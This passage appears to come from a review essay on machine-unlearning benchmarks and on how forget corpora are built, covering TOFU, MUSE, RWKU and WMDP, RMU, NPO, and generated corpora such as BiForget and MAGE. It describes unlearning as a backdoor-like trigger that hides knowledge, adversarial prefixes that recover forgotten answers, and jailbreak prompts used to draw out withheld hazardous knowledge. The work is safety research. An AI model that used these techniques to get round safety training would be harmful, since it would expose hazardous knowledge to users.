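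The reference model scores about 30 on questions about text it was not trained on, so a model that scores zero is broken. Without this comparison, gradient ascent would appear to remove knowledge more thoroughly than any other method in the table.

The methods also rank differently on news and on the novels. The *Who's Harry Potter?* method makes the model forget a lot of the news and almost nothing of the novels, while the first version of NPO does the reverse. The two experiments also used different base models, which may explain part of the difference. Still, if rankings change this much between two harmless targets in one benchmark, a method's rank on harmless text is weak evidence of its rank on virology.

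*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises MUSE because its questions cover only a very small part of the text that the model is supposed to forget. This is a drawback of using realistic documents, since TOFU's questions can cover every fact to be removed.

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is more realistic because it uses 200 famous people whom models already know from pretraining. It supplies only a name and the original model, with no forget or retain corpus, because a company may not be able to find every document that taught a model about someone. The paper suggests having the model write its own forget corpus. The benchmark has 13,131 forget questions, more than half of them designed to trick the model into revealing what it was meant to forget. The researchers kept only questions that Llama 3 could already answer, so a later failure is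 more likely to reflect forgetting than ignorance.

The retain side consisted of 11,379 questions about neighbours, meaning people and things linked from the target's Wikipedia page, and general tests such as MMLU. It was hard to remove knowledge of a person without damaging knowledge of the neighbours, and removing several people together was much harder than removing one.

Jin and colleagues prefer people to hazardous abilities as unlearning targets because a person has clearer boundaries. This is true of a person's name but less true of knowledge about the person. For example, it is unclear whether a model that must forget Stephen King should still know who wrote the novel behind the film *The Shining*, because that fact is about both King and the film, just as the fact about purines was about both gout and general biochemistry.

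RWKU can't offer a true reference model, because nobody is going to pretrain Llama 3 again without the text about its targets, such as Stephen King. Adding the facts by fine-tuning would make a reference model possible, but *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that this would defeat the purpose of the benchmark.

### Which way each difference pushes the result

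The largest difference is that hazardous knowledge depends on general science. A model can't know much virology without knowing how cells copy genetic material, and doctors need that knowledge too. Nothing else depends on where an invented author was born, so removal looks cleaner in TOFU than it would be for a hazard. Eldan and Russinovich similarly doubted that their own method would work as well on textbooks, which have fewer distinctive names and more general ideas. The list of 1,500 replacements illustrates the problem, because "Quidditch" has no use outside the novels, but most technical terms in a virology paper also appear in harmless papers.

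Names also make the task easier. GPT-4 wrote TOFU's questions from a prompt that required the author's full name in each one, so a method can do well by making the model react to the name. A question about growing cells contains no such name. Thaker and colleagues found that popular benchmarks usually keep forget and retain questions separate, and that even loose links between them could make a method fail badly. This suggests that the original scores overstate how easily the two kinds of knowledge can be separated.

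Larger forget sets also do more damage. TOFU contains only about 0.15 million tokens in total, yet its harder versions, which remove more authors, damaged the models far more than the two-author version did. Lee and colleagues found that performance on retained news also got worse when they enlarged the news forget corpus from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens. Part of TOFU's effect may come from the length of training. With five passes through the data in batches of 32, removing two authors takes about six updates to the model, compared with about sixty for twenty authors. Either way, removing a whole field of biology will probably do more damage than the two-author result suggests.

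Repetition in the training data probably matters too. A model meets an important scientific fact in many papers, textbooks and languages, and the Russian questions about Harry Potter show how much knowledge can survive when a method blocks only some of the ways to reach it. If researchers must train longer to block the others, collateral damage at a given level of forgetting should rise. Results on TOFU's fictional authors, who have only one source each, would then be too optimistic.

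The effect of late learning is less clear. TOFU's facts are added in a brief fine-tuning stage, after the model has learned everything else. A developer could remove all the fictional authors by going back to the pretrained model, which still knows its real authors and world facts. No earlier version of a model has all of its general biology and none of its virology. Late learning therefore makes the removed facts look easier to separate from general knowledge than hazardous facts are.

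The model's knowledge of the other invented authors may be fragile, because it learned them recently, in the same round of fine-tuning as the targets and from question-answer pairs with the same format. When Maini and colleagues removed ten invented authors from Llama-2-7B by combining gradient ascent with ordinary training on retain data, scores fell sharply on the remaining invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts. They took this as a sign that knowledge closer to the target is more entangled with it. But the model also learned the invented authors more recently than the real ones, which could also explain the larger drop. The gap between real authors and world facts is better evidence of entanglement, since the model knew both from pretraining.

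Shared style may also make forget and retain knowledge seem more entangled in TOFU than in WMDP. TOFU's forget and retain question-answer pairs are written alike and differ only in content. WMDP's first experiments used research papers and code as forget data and Wikipedia as retain data, which a model could separate partly by style. A method might therefore do badly on TOFU and well on WMDP even if virology is harder to remove than facts about TOFU's fictional authors.

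Fictional and copyrighted stand-ins probably make hazardous knowledge look easier to separate from other knowledge than it is. The exception is the measured damage to knowledge about TOFU's other invented authors, which could overestimate or underestimate the damage from removing hazardous knowledge. It would help if researchers always reported results for TOFU's three groups of retain questions separately, because the single utility score combines measurements with different biases.

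### What stand-ins are good for

The best argument for TOFU is that it lets researchers check whether their test of forgetting works. Maini and colleagues compared reference models fine-tuned on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data, using questions about authors that none of the models had seen. The p-values ranged from 0.77 to 0.99, so the test found no significant difference between models that all lacked this knowledge. When they compared a reference model with one that had learned the 20 authors to be forgotten, the p-value was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$. To run the same check for a real hazard, researchers would have to pretrain a large model again.

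Fictional data also makes experiments easier to control and reproduce. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning, and one reason is surely that anyone with modest hardware can repeat an experiment. The original ones ran on two graphics cards. If a method can't remove 40 invented question-answer pairs without leaving obvious traces, I'd want strong evidence before trusting it to remove knowledge of virology. Success is less informative than failure, because many features of the task make it easier.

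A direct test of transfer would run the same methods on harmless and hazardous targets and compare the rankings. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested their method on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, and report average gains over earlier methods of about 25% on Llama models and 33% on Qwen models. But averages over all three benchmarks don't show whether a method that does best on TOFU's invented authors also does best on WMDP's hazardous knowledge. Lizzo and Heck describe a comparison of forget corpora in which computer-written text did nearly as well as expert-selected text for both biosecurity and fiction. This suggests that some choices about data may transfer between fiction and hazards, even if rankings of methods don't.

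Researchers can also make these substitutes a harder test of removal. *RepSelect* (2026) removes knowledge of ten of RWKU's celebrities together and uses passages about the next ten as its retain corpus. The two sets of passages match in style and topic, so a method can't succeed just by damaging everything that reads like a celebrity biography.

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) offer more realistic invented facts in *FICTIONALQA*, although they built their data to study how models memorise text. They started with an imaginary event, expanded it into an outline of people and places, and generated documents about it in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. A language model tried to answer each question about the fiction with and without the source document, so that the researchers could set aside questions it could answer without the document.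 The fiction made up 5% of each training batch, and the rest was ordinary web text. Models learned the facts better from the varied documents than from plain structured lists.

An unlearning experiment with these documents would come closer to how a model learns real science, because each fact appears in several forms among unrelated text. But Kirchenbauer and colleagues deliberately kept the events separate from real-world facts, which makes the data clean but leaves out the dependence on general knowledge that makes hazardous knowledge difficult to remove. Removing a real but harmless field such as medicine from a small model, as some of the filtering experiments did, keeps that dependence and still allows comparison with a model retrained without the field, though this requires pretraining the model more than once.

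## Forget corpora assembled from papers and code

In TOFU, the question-answer pairs used to train the model on invented authors also serve as the forget corpus. For a real hazard, researchers have to collect the text themselves. Li and colleagues warn that specifying the wrong body of knowledge will make unlearning delete too little or too much. They used different procedures to build the forget corpora for biology and cybersecurity, and made none for chemistry.

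### Biology: the papers behind the questions

Li and colleagues gathered the papers behind WMDP's biology questions from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and used them as the forget corpus.

A paper entered the corpus because someone had written a question from it, and that question may depend on a single sentence. Li and colleagues describe no later step for marking the hazardous sentences or removing the harmless ones. An advantage of the procedure is that it needed no second definition of hazard, because the experts had already decided which research was worrying when they wrote the questions.

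### Cybersecurity: search, then grade

For cybersecurity, the researchers worked from search terms:

1. They searched GitHub for passages that matched about twenty terms, mostly the names of attack techniques.
2. They gave each passage to Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, which had to explain its reasoning and then rate the passage from 0 to 10 for detailed technical content about offensive hacking.
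3. They kept only passages with a rating of 9 or 10.

Under the grading instructions, a passage qualifies if it has enough procedural detail or code for a reader to carry out an attack. Text that merely discusses attacks doesn't qualify, nor does a software licence or a reading list on hacking. The instructions in effect define hazard for each passage, which the biology corpus lacks. But the grades depend on one model's judgement, and Li and colleagues don't report how often human experts would agree with it. The high cut-off also excludes borderline passages, which makes the corpus purer but reduces its coverage.

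Grading the passages made selection stricter, but it clearly wasn't enough to protect introductory knowledge of computer security. In results that Thaker and colleagues reproduce from the WMDP paper, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's computer security questions from 65.0% to 45.0%, but lowered its score on college computer science by only one point. The pattern was similar in biology, where the model's score fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on virology and from 68.1% to 63.2% on college biology. The two fields differ in too many ways for these results to give a fair comparison of the corpora.

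### Chemistry: questions without a corpus

The chemistry questions suggest why Li and colleagues doubted that unlearning would be worth the damage. Nearly a third (130 of 412) test general knowledge of the materials and their properties, so a forget corpus on the same topics would contain a lot of ordinary chemistry. By comparison, only 13% of the cybersecurity questions test background knowledge.

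Leaving chemistry out also made it possible to check whether unlearning spread to other subjects. After RMU training on the biology and cybersecurity corpora, Zephyr-7B still scored 45.8% on the chemistry questions, the same as before. RMU's effect therefore depended on the subject of the training text and didn't extend to all questions about weapons. CUT, the earlier method, lowered the chemistry score by about four points.

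### What a whole paper contains

Suppose a researcher adds a paper on gout to a forget corpus because it reports a new finding about urate crystals. The introduction explains that the kidneys remove uric acid from the blood. The methods section describes how nurses took and stored blood samples and which statistical test the team used. The discussion compares gout with other joint diseases. Only a few paragraphs contain the finding the researcher wanted the model to forget, but the forget loss applies to every paragraph in the paper.

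Real passages from the biology corpus have the same problem. Pal and colleagues print two examples. One is about antibiotic resistance in the bacteria that cause urinary infections, which is everyday clinical medicine, and the other is about modified viruses as carriers for vaccines. When they asked unlearned models to continue these passages, the models produced nonsense. Most people would count that as damage, at least for the first passage.

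Li and colleagues prepared their text more carefully for three harmless subjects, economics, law and physics, which they offered as extra unlearning tests. They took openly licensed textbooks, removed the contents pages, acknowledgements, indexes, citations, links and most equations and exercises, and split the rest into paragraphs. Even after this cleaning, a paragraph can contain general knowledge. When they used CUT to remove law from Zephyr-7B, its score on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. Removing physics hardly affected mathematics, but the model had scored only 34.6% on mathematics to begin with, so its score had little room to fall.

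RMU can't make up for a mixed corpus, because it treats every token alike. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) compares RMU with a gentler method called PINT. When a model reads "The kidneys remove uric acid from the", its activations carry information about the topic and the grammar as well as the next word. PINT tries to remove only the information that helps predict the next word, while RMU removes all of it. The paper proves that RMU's forget loss, multiplied by a constant, is an upper limit on the quantity that PINT reduces. So if RMU's loss reached zero, the activations could no longer help predict the next word, but they would also have lost all their other information. PINT is more selective about what it removes from each activation, but its forget loss still covers the whole forget corpus, including the sentence about kidneys.

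### Thirty articles instead of six hundred

Most of the WMDP articles are unnecessary for getting a low score. The benchmark supplies about 25,000 articles on biology and cybersecurity, but RMU's standard procedure uses only the first 600 in each field. Pal and colleagues tested whether even fewer would be enough by looking for a coreset, a small part of a dataset that gives about the same training result as the whole.

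Pal and colleagues treated the 600 articles as the full forget corpus and drew random subsets of 10%, 5% and 1%, or 60, 30 and 6 articles. Standard RMU makes one pass through the full corpus. For the subsets, they used 10, 20 and 100 passes respectively, so the model always processed 600 articles in total, counting repeats.

They ran the experiment on Zephyr-7B with RMU and NPO, the restrained form of gradient ascent. The table shows their biology results converted to accuracy, so a lower score means more forgetting. The results for subsets are averages over five random draws.

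| Forget articles | Passes with RMU | Biology questions, RMU | MMLU, RMU | Biology questions, NPO | MMLU, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 64.7% | 58.5% | 64.7% | 58.5% |
| 600 | 1 | 30.5% | 57.5% | 25.9% | 52.2% |
| 60 | 10 | 27.6% | 56.7% | 25.5% | 50.7% |
| 30 | 20 | 28.0% | 56.7% | 27.5% | 54.1% |

With RMU, thirty articles lowered the biology score slightly more than all 600 did, and MMLU fell by less than one additional point. On the cybersecurity questions, RMU reached 26.7% with thirty articles and 26.4% with 600. Six biology articles were enough for RMU, though it needed more than 70 passes through them. NPO needed about thirty articles to come close to its result with the full set.

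Pal and colleagues also tried three rules for choosing the articles. One favoured articles that produced large changes in training, another favoured typical members of groups of similar articles, and the third used a measure of how well the model had memorised each article. None was reliably better than a random draw. None of the rules selected for hazardous content, so the experiment doesn't show whether the thirty most dangerous articles would work better than thirty harmless ones.

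The same effect appeared in MUSE, the benchmark of news and novels, but less consistently. When RMU trained on a random tenth of the news forget corpus, scores on questions about the forgotten news averaged 18.9, with a standard deviation of 22.0 between draws. The choice of articles therefore seems to matter far more for news than for WMDP. Pal and colleagues suspect that small subsets work because the texts in a forget corpus are related, and they expect the effect to be weaker for independent texts. News stories probably have less in common than virology papers, which would fit this explanation, but RMU may instead be less stable on the news task.

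### Whether the small corpora do the same job

Models with similar scores could still differ, so Pal and colleagues compared them in other ways. They mixed, in varying proportions, the parameters of a model unlearned on a subset of the articles with those of a model unlearned on all 600. The mixtures scored about the same on the forget questions as the two original models, which suggests that training had led to closely related solutions.

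They also attacked the models by placing specially optimised text before each biology question. Accuracy rose from 30.5% to 52.3% for the model unlearned on 600 articles, and from 28.0% to 48.7% for models unlearned on thirty. Unlearning on the small corpus was therefore no less robust to this attack. Both results are evidence against the idea that RMU erases knowledge, because changing the prompt can't restore facts that the parameters no longer contain.

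Pal and colleagues took models unlearned with NPO and fine-tuned them on up to 600 examples of unrelated text, either school mathematics problems or news. The models recovered some of the forgotten knowledge. In some cases, such as biology after training on mathematics, those unlearned on small subsets recovered more, and faster, than those unlearned on the larger corpus. So a varied corpus may make forgetting last longer even when it doesn't improve the score measured right after unlearning.

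### Keywords on their own

Pal and colleagues then tested how much of the effect came from individual words. They used OpenAI's o1 model to extract every word related to chemistry, biology or disease from the biology articles, kept those words in their original order, and ran RMU on the result for 300 passes. This produced most of the forgetting that the original articles did. The instructions to o1 covered scientific words of any kind, not specifically hazardous ones, so table salt and penicillin would count as keywords.

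The keywords may also explain why a random sample is enough. A random 5% of the 600 articles contained about 14% of the keywords in the full set, because papers in the same field share much of their vocabulary.

The experiment doesn't isolate vocabulary completely, because a list of keywords in their original order still conveys some knowledge. "The kidneys remove uric acid from the blood" becomes "kidneys uric acid blood", and anyone who has studied physiology could guess the sentence. Shuffling the keywords across articles would break most of these links between words. If RMU still worked on the shuffled keywords, it would be hard to argue that the method needed the facts.

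### Redundant text or sensitive words

These results could mean that the corpus is redundant, so that a few articles are enough to represent the rest. They could instead mean that RMU makes the model malfunction when certain words appear, and that a few articles contain enough of those words.

One plausible reading of redundancy is that a model stores knowledge of virology in a connected way, so that training on a few examples disrupts its knowledge of the whole field. Li and colleagues hoped for something like this when they set out to remove a domain using a limited sample. Redundancy can't mean that the articles all state the same facts, because six articles could answer only a small fraction of WMDP's biology questions.

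Two kinds of test can help distinguish lost knowledge from a reaction to words. Researchers can use the words in questions that have nothing to do with the forgotten knowledge, or ask about that knowledge without using the words. A model that has lost the knowledge should pass the first test and fail the second, while one that is reacting to the words should do the opposite.

Thaker and colleagues ran the first test, replacing one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19 and a common term in the biology corpus. The correct answer was still there, and the original Zephyr-7B generally did a little better than before. The RMU model's accuracy fell by 28 points across MMLU, to near chance. Forgetting some virology would not explain why a virus among the wrong answers makes the model fail questions on unrelated subjects such as history.

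Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with nine unlearning methods in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. They report an average accuracy reduction rate of 23.3 for three methods that work on activations, including RMU, and 43.3 for six related to NPO, so the problem isn't confined to RMU. They compare unlearning to planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. In their comparison, words from the forget corpus act as the trigger, and the knowledge stays in the model but is hidden. In line with this, the RMU model did worse on the altered questions when the researchers pushed its activations further from their normal values.

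In one of their experiments, they added random noise to the activations that the model was supposed to preserve on retain text. This recovered about a third of RMU's lost accuracy on the altered questions, while scores on the WMDP questions stayed low. The extreme reaction to a single word is therefore partly avoidable, and RMU doesn't need all of it to lower the WMDP score. But a WMDP question usually contains several technical words, so a weaker reaction to each might still be enough to keep the score low.

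In the second test, from *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small Llama model forget 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, the loss of an American space shuttle in 1986. They then tested the model with three kinds of question. Direct questions named the disaster, indirect ones described it in other words, such as by its date, and reverse ones gave the fact and asked for the event. They counted a fact as known if the model answered any wording of a question about it correctly.

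Before unlearning, direct questions drew out 92% of the facts. After RMU, they drew out only 4%, but direct and indirect questions together drew out 80%, and reverse questions drew out all of the facts. The model could still use the knowledge when the question left out the name. Its score also fell from 70% to 56% on harmless questions that used the forgotten topic's words in another sense, such as one about the ocean trench Challenger Deep.

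These tests favour the reaction to words as at least a large part of what RMU does, but no single experiment covers both sides for hazardous knowledge. Peleg and colleagues used a small model and a forget corpus of short questions about a historical disaster, which has a more distinctive name than a field of biology does. An experiment is still needed that asks WMDP's questions in plain language, without their technical terms. This may be difficult because some facts in virology can hardly be stated without those terms.

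The failure of simple classifiers to recover answers from CUT models' activations doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed either. If technical words distort the activations, a classifier trained on those activations would fail whether or not the knowledge was still in the parameters.

### Whether the corpus draws the boundary

With RMU, the choice of articles in the forget corpus seems to have little effect, at least on the WMDP and MMLU scores. This suggests that the corpus does not define what the model loses, though people often treat it as the definition of what a model should lose. If it did, adding or removing articles would change what the model forgets.

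Removing articles on a subject from the forget corpus may not protect that subject. Suppose a hospital asks a developer to spare antibiotic resistance, and the developer deletes every article on it. The remaining articles will still name many of the same bacteria and drugs. If RMU disrupts the model's processing of those names, the model may lose its knowledge of antibiotic resistance anyway. Protecting that knowledge would probably require retain text that uses the same names, and Peleg and colleagues argue that the retain side determines the effective extent of forgetting.

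Their results also suggest that the corpus matters more for other methods. When they replaced an earlier set of training questions with one that marked the boundary in more detail, the share of Challenger facts that at least one question could draw out fell from 96% to 12% for NPO but stayed at 100% for RMU. So a carefully built forget corpus may still be worth the effort if the method can make use of it.

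Different corpora might also remove different facts while producing the same total score, since two models that each answer 28% of the biology questions correctly could fail on different ones. Researchers could check this by unlearning separate copies of the model on several different sets of thirty articles and comparing their answers question by question. If each copy failed mainly on questions written from its own articles, the choice of corpus would be affecting which facts are removed.

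## Forget corpora written by language models

WMDP's biology corpus depended on experts to choose its papers. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues note that such work may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The corpus also covers only one field, so a developer worried about another would need new experts, a new threat model and new sources of text.

Training on a scraped forget corpus can damage abilities that the researchers meant to keep. Zhu and colleagues tested CTFTime, a corpus that other researchers had scraped from write-ups of hacking competitions. RMU training on it lowered Mistral-7B's WMDP cybersecurity score from 41.5% to 27.0%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 50.2% to 4.5%. Several groups have therefore tried having a language model write the corpus.

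### A textbook from one word

The method of Zhu and colleagues needs only the name of a domain, such as "biosecurity":

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, names ten subdomains.
2. For each subdomain it writes 20 bullet points at each of four levels: elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD. This gives 800 points.
3. It writes five textbook-style chapters on each point, 4,000 in all.
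4. A program splits the chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest.

If the domain were gout, the elementary-school chapters would have to explain what a joint is, and the longer sentences about joints would end up in the forget corpus.

In this procedure, a person supplies one word and GPT-4o-mini writes the text to be forgotten, without anyone specifying what is hazardous. The word "biosecurity" is a problem because it usually means protection against biological threats. The paper's two sample passages from the biosecurity corpus are about cooperation with indigenous communities and the role of tea in staying healthy. The cybersecurity samples are about learning from incidents and sharing information on threats. Most developers would want a model to keep the knowledge in all these samples.

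The researchers compared the textbook corpora with WMDP's expert corpora and two simpler automatic ones. For the "key facts" corpus, GPT-4o-mini named five subdomains and then listed key facts within them, 20,000 in all, without the reading levels, bullet points or chapters. The "filtered" corpus contained existing documents selected by topic. They unlearned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B with RMU, representation rerouting (RR, a form of circuit breaking) and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), always with WikiText as the retain corpus. Their overall score was

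$$U = -0.5\,S_f + 0.5\,S_r$$

where $S_f$ is the percentage change in WMDP accuracy and $S_r$ is the average percentage change on three general tests. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after unlearning, and the last row averages $U$ over the six experiments. Before unlearning, Mistral scored 67.5% and Llama 3 scored 71.0%.

| Model and method | Expert | Textbook | Key facts | Filtered |
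|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RMU | 30.9% | 30.9% | 45.7% | 31.7% |
| Mistral, RR | 28.0% | 31.8% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Mistral, ELM | 32.3% | 34.0% | 52.2% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3, RMU | 27.8% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3, RR | 29.2% | 37.7% | 67.2% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3, ELM | 56.7% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 39.6% |
| Average $U$ | 22.5 | 17.8 | 8.7 | 14.5 |

Zhu and colleagues call the textbook corpora comparable to the expert ones. That is generous for biology, where the expert corpus had the higher $U$ in five of six experiments. For cybersecurity the textbook corpus had the higher average, 17.3 against 15.0, but only because of one experiment, in which Mistral's GSM8K accuracy collapsed to 3.7% after RR with the expert corpus. Without that experiment the expert corpus is slightly ahead, 17.6 to 16.8. The collapse still shows that expert selection doesn't guarantee a safe corpus.

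The filtered corpora were a weak baseline because they were selected with the terms "Biology" and "Computer Science" and so covered whole sciences, while the textbook prompts named only biosecurity and cybersecurity. With RR, the filtered corpus lowered Mistral's college biology score from 72.9% to chance level.

The researchers also relied on experts indirectly. For each corpus, they tried many training settings and reported the three with the best $U$, which includes accuracy on WMDP's expert-written questions. A developer who had only the name of a new domain would have no such questions and would have to choose the settings some other way.

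### The target model as author

A forget corpus written by another model reflects that model's knowledge, which may differ from the target model's. In *From Domains to Instances*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore have the target model write its own forget corpus. Their method, BiForget, used GPT-5 once to produce the prompt templates and uses the target model for everything else.

The model first lists concepts in the domain. It then writes about each one in several formats and with varying randomness, and a classifier discards text outside the domain. Generation stops when new text hardly changes the average difference in meaning between passages. To find knowledge that ordinary prompts miss, a second stage uses jailbreak prompts and collects question-answer pairs to which the model assigns unusually high probability, a sign that it may have memorised them.

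The boundary of the forget corpus depends on what the target model associates with the domain's name. The classifier checks each passage's topic, so a passage on hand-washing in hospitals could pass as easily as one on a dangerous technique.

Xu and colleagues give a theoretical argument for using the target model. Let $p_f$ be the distribution of the text that it should forget and $q$ the distribution of the generated text. If $g_f$ and $g(q)$ are the average training gradients on each, then under a smoothness assumption with constant $L$,

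$$\lVert g(q) - g_f \rVert \le L\,W_1(q, p_f)$$

where $W_1$ measures the distance between the two distributions. They assume that the target model's writing is closer to $p_f$ than another model's would be, because the target trained on that text, and conclude that its gradient must be closer too. The conclusion doesn't follow. The inequality only limits how large the error can be, and a corpus with a lower limit can still have the larger error.

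The experiments are better evidence. Llama 3 8B answered 71.1% of WMDP's biology questions correctly before unlearning. BiForget's corpus lowered this to 26.5% with RMU, 29.3% with ELM and 24.4% with OBLIVIATE, while the expert corpus lowered it to about 28%, 32% and 32%. The textbook corpus lowered it to 33.0% with RMU but only to about 60% with the other two methods. On cybersecurity, the expert corpus did best with all three methods. Xu and colleagues attribute this to Llama 3's weaker knowledge of the subject, since it started at only 47.2%.

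These comparisons can differ between studies, even with the same settings. For ELM on Llama 3, Xu and colleagues followed the settings in the textbook study, but their biology score was 32.2% with the expert corpus and 60.2% with the textbook one. In the textbook study, the scores were 56.7% and 45.0% respectively, which reverses the order. A developer therefore can't conclude much from a difference of a few points between two corpora.

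The evidence for the second stage is weaker still. The researchers tested it by making a model forget Harry Potter with gradient ascent, leaving out the jailbreak prompts, the memorisation check or both. Leaving out both moved a measure of privacy leakage, for which zero is ideal, from −15.1 to −24.5. But even with the full corpus, gradient ascent reduced the model's score on retained knowledge to zero, so the test only shows how the second stage affects a model that is already broken.

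### A corpus recovered from a name

A person who asks a company to remove private information may have to send that information again, and the company can't easily tell whether a submitted forget corpus covers someone else's data or hides an attack. MAGE, the method in *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), needs only a name or short description from the person and recovers the rest from the model.

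MAGE prompts the model ten times to write short statements about the target and extracts the people, works, dates and other items mentioned. Each item's score is the share of answers that contain it. If seven answers about Stephen King mention *The Shining*, the novel scores 0.7 and is kept, while a title mentioned once scores 0.1 and is dropped. MAGE then prompts the model to describe how each remaining item relates to the target, which brings up more items, and repeats this for two or three rounds. The result is a graph of associations in which the edge from $u$ to $v$ has weight $w(u,v)$, which is $v$'s share of the items mentioned in answers about $u$.

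To turn the graph into a corpus, a program takes random walks from the target, moving from $u$ to $v$ with probability

$$p(v \mid u) \propto w(u,v)\left(\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{vis}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\mathrm{vis}(v)$ counts earlier visits and $\alpha$ was 1. Walks therefore favour strong associations but gradually spread to others. For each pair of neighbouring items on a walk, the model writes a statement and converts it into a question whose answer is the target's name. Walks that avoid the target provide questions about neighbours for the model to keep.

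MAGE did well on RWKU's celebrities. With NPO, it lowered Llama 2 7B's average score on the forget questions for eight people from 0.68 to 0.33, while a corpus that GPT-4o had written from Wikipedia lowered it to 0.37. Both also did a lot of damage to knowledge of neighbours, lowering that score from 0.69 to 0.40 with MAGE and 0.45 with the Wikipedia corpus. MAGE had more trouble recovering TOFU's invented authors. After gradient ascent on MAGE's corpus, the model still gave correct answers an average probability of 0.15, compared with 0.04 after training on TOFU's own question-answer pairs, but MAGE did less damage to other knowledge.

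A fact belongs in this corpus if the model mentions the items in it often enough. That rule makes some sense for a celebrity but is a poor one for hazards, because the most dangerous detail may be one that a model gives only in reply to a well-chosen question. Li, Zhang and colleagues did not test hazardous knowledge, and a field of science, unlike a celebrity, has no single name that could be the answer to every question.

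Different models also need different corpora. For example, Llama 3 8B associated Taylor Swift strongly with her full name, but Llama 2 7B did not. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) also uses a graph, but to find facts from which a model could infer a forgotten one. It then removes enough of those facts to break every path to the forgotten one.

### Specifying only what to keep

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, reverse the task. They specify what a model should keep, such as medicine, and train it to forget everything else. Their forget text is whatever the model happens to generate, with no topic at all. The forget loss is

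$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[\log p_\theta(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_u) - T\log V$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model's distribution over texts, $p_u$ is the uniform distribution, $T$ is the length of the text and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Lowering this loss pushes the model towards treating every next token as equally likely. Ordinary training on medical instructions, or on mathematics in a second set of experiments, works against that push in the chosen field. When an output is close enough to uniform, a separate check replaces it with a fixed refusal so that users don't see gibberish.

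The medical version blocked almost all jailbreaks. On one set of attacks, the success rate fell from 52.5% to zero for Llama 3.2 1B and from 29.2% to 0.3% for OLMo 2 7B. After unlearning from a list of 40,000 harmful examples instead, the rates were 21.0% for Llama and 42.1% for OLMo. Average accuracy on four medical tests fell slightly, from 36.7% to 36.1% for Llama and from 50.6% to 47.5% for OLMo. Performance outside medicine fell severely, as intended. OLMo's GSM8K accuracy dropped from 71.3% to 0.4%, and its MMLU score ended near chance.

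Here the retain corpus alone defines the boundary, so nobody has to describe a hazard. This suits a mathematics tutor, which doesn't need virology, but it may suit a medical assistant less well. Sasaki and colleagues found that the model's activations for harmful prompts were far from those for medical prompts, which explains why the model forgot how to answer the harmful ones. Activations for harmless questions about health and biology were closer, and the model could still answer some of them. Hazardous virology would probably be close to medicine too, so a model that kept medicine might also keep the hazardous knowledge most closely related to it. The main experiments did not use WMDP to check this.

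The forgetting was also shallow. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on 400 general instructions, the attack success rate rose to about 40%.

### Faults in generated text

Language models invent facts, and BiForget's jailbreak prompts make this more likely. In one printed sample for Harry Potter, a character called Dr. Al offers Harry a contract. One for biosecurity is a villain's speech about taking over the world. Unlearning these passages can't remove a real fact, although it may disrupt the model's use of related words.

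To test how much invented facts matter, Li, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 mark MAGE's question-answer pairs as true or false, then ran unlearning on mixtures ranging from entirely false to entirely true. The results hardly changed. They suggest that matching the model's memories matters more than accuracy. A simpler explanation is that the forget loss applied only to the answers, which were the target's name, so a false question about Taylor Swift trains the model not to say "Taylor Swift" just as a true one does. For hazardous knowledge, where the answers would be many different facts, false text might matter much more.

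A generator may also refuse to write about a hazard, or write something bland. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but it may explain one of their results. They also had Mistral and Llama 3 write textbook corpora, and tested these with RR. Mistral's biosecurity text lowered Mistral's own WMDP score to 27.2%, lower than GPT-4o-mini's text did. Llama 3's text left Mistral at 49.4% and Llama 3 at 53.1%. Llama 3 probably didn't lack the knowledge, because it started with a higher WMDP score than Mistral, and its Harry Potter text worked about as well as the other models'. Safety training may have made it cautious about biosecurity.

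Coverage is also uneven because, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, a model with weak knowledge of a domain writes a poor corpus about it. For one fictitious author in TOFU, MAGE recovered the birthplace and a literary prize but missed the parents' occupations, and it mixed real book titles with invented ones. *Data-Free Privacy-Preserving for LLMs via Model Inversion and Selective Unlearning* (2026), whose method also works without the original data, describes how updates based on too little data spread across entangled representations, so that the model either keeps private facts or loses useful abilities.

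A uniform style can also limit forgetting. TOFU's question-answer pairs all look alike, so Xu and colleagues had the target model rephrase them. When the model had to forget two authors, forget quality rose for all five methods, from 0.08 to 0.92 with OBLIVIATE but only from 0.27 to 0.33 with NPO. The rephrased corpus was also larger, so extra training may explain part of the gain. Textbook chapters written from one template could have the same weakness, and a method might disrupt the textbook style along with the subject.

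Finally, a pipeline that overcomes these faults creates a new danger, because an attacker would want a complete, accurate and well-organised account of what a model knows about a hazard. BiForget's second stage searches for high-risk knowledge that the model would normally withhold and saves it to a file, whereas the scraped WMDP passages were already public. A developer could reduce the risk by generating the text on a secure machine and deleting it after training, but then other researchers couldn't inspect the corpus or repeat the experiment.

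### Whether quality measures predict forgetting

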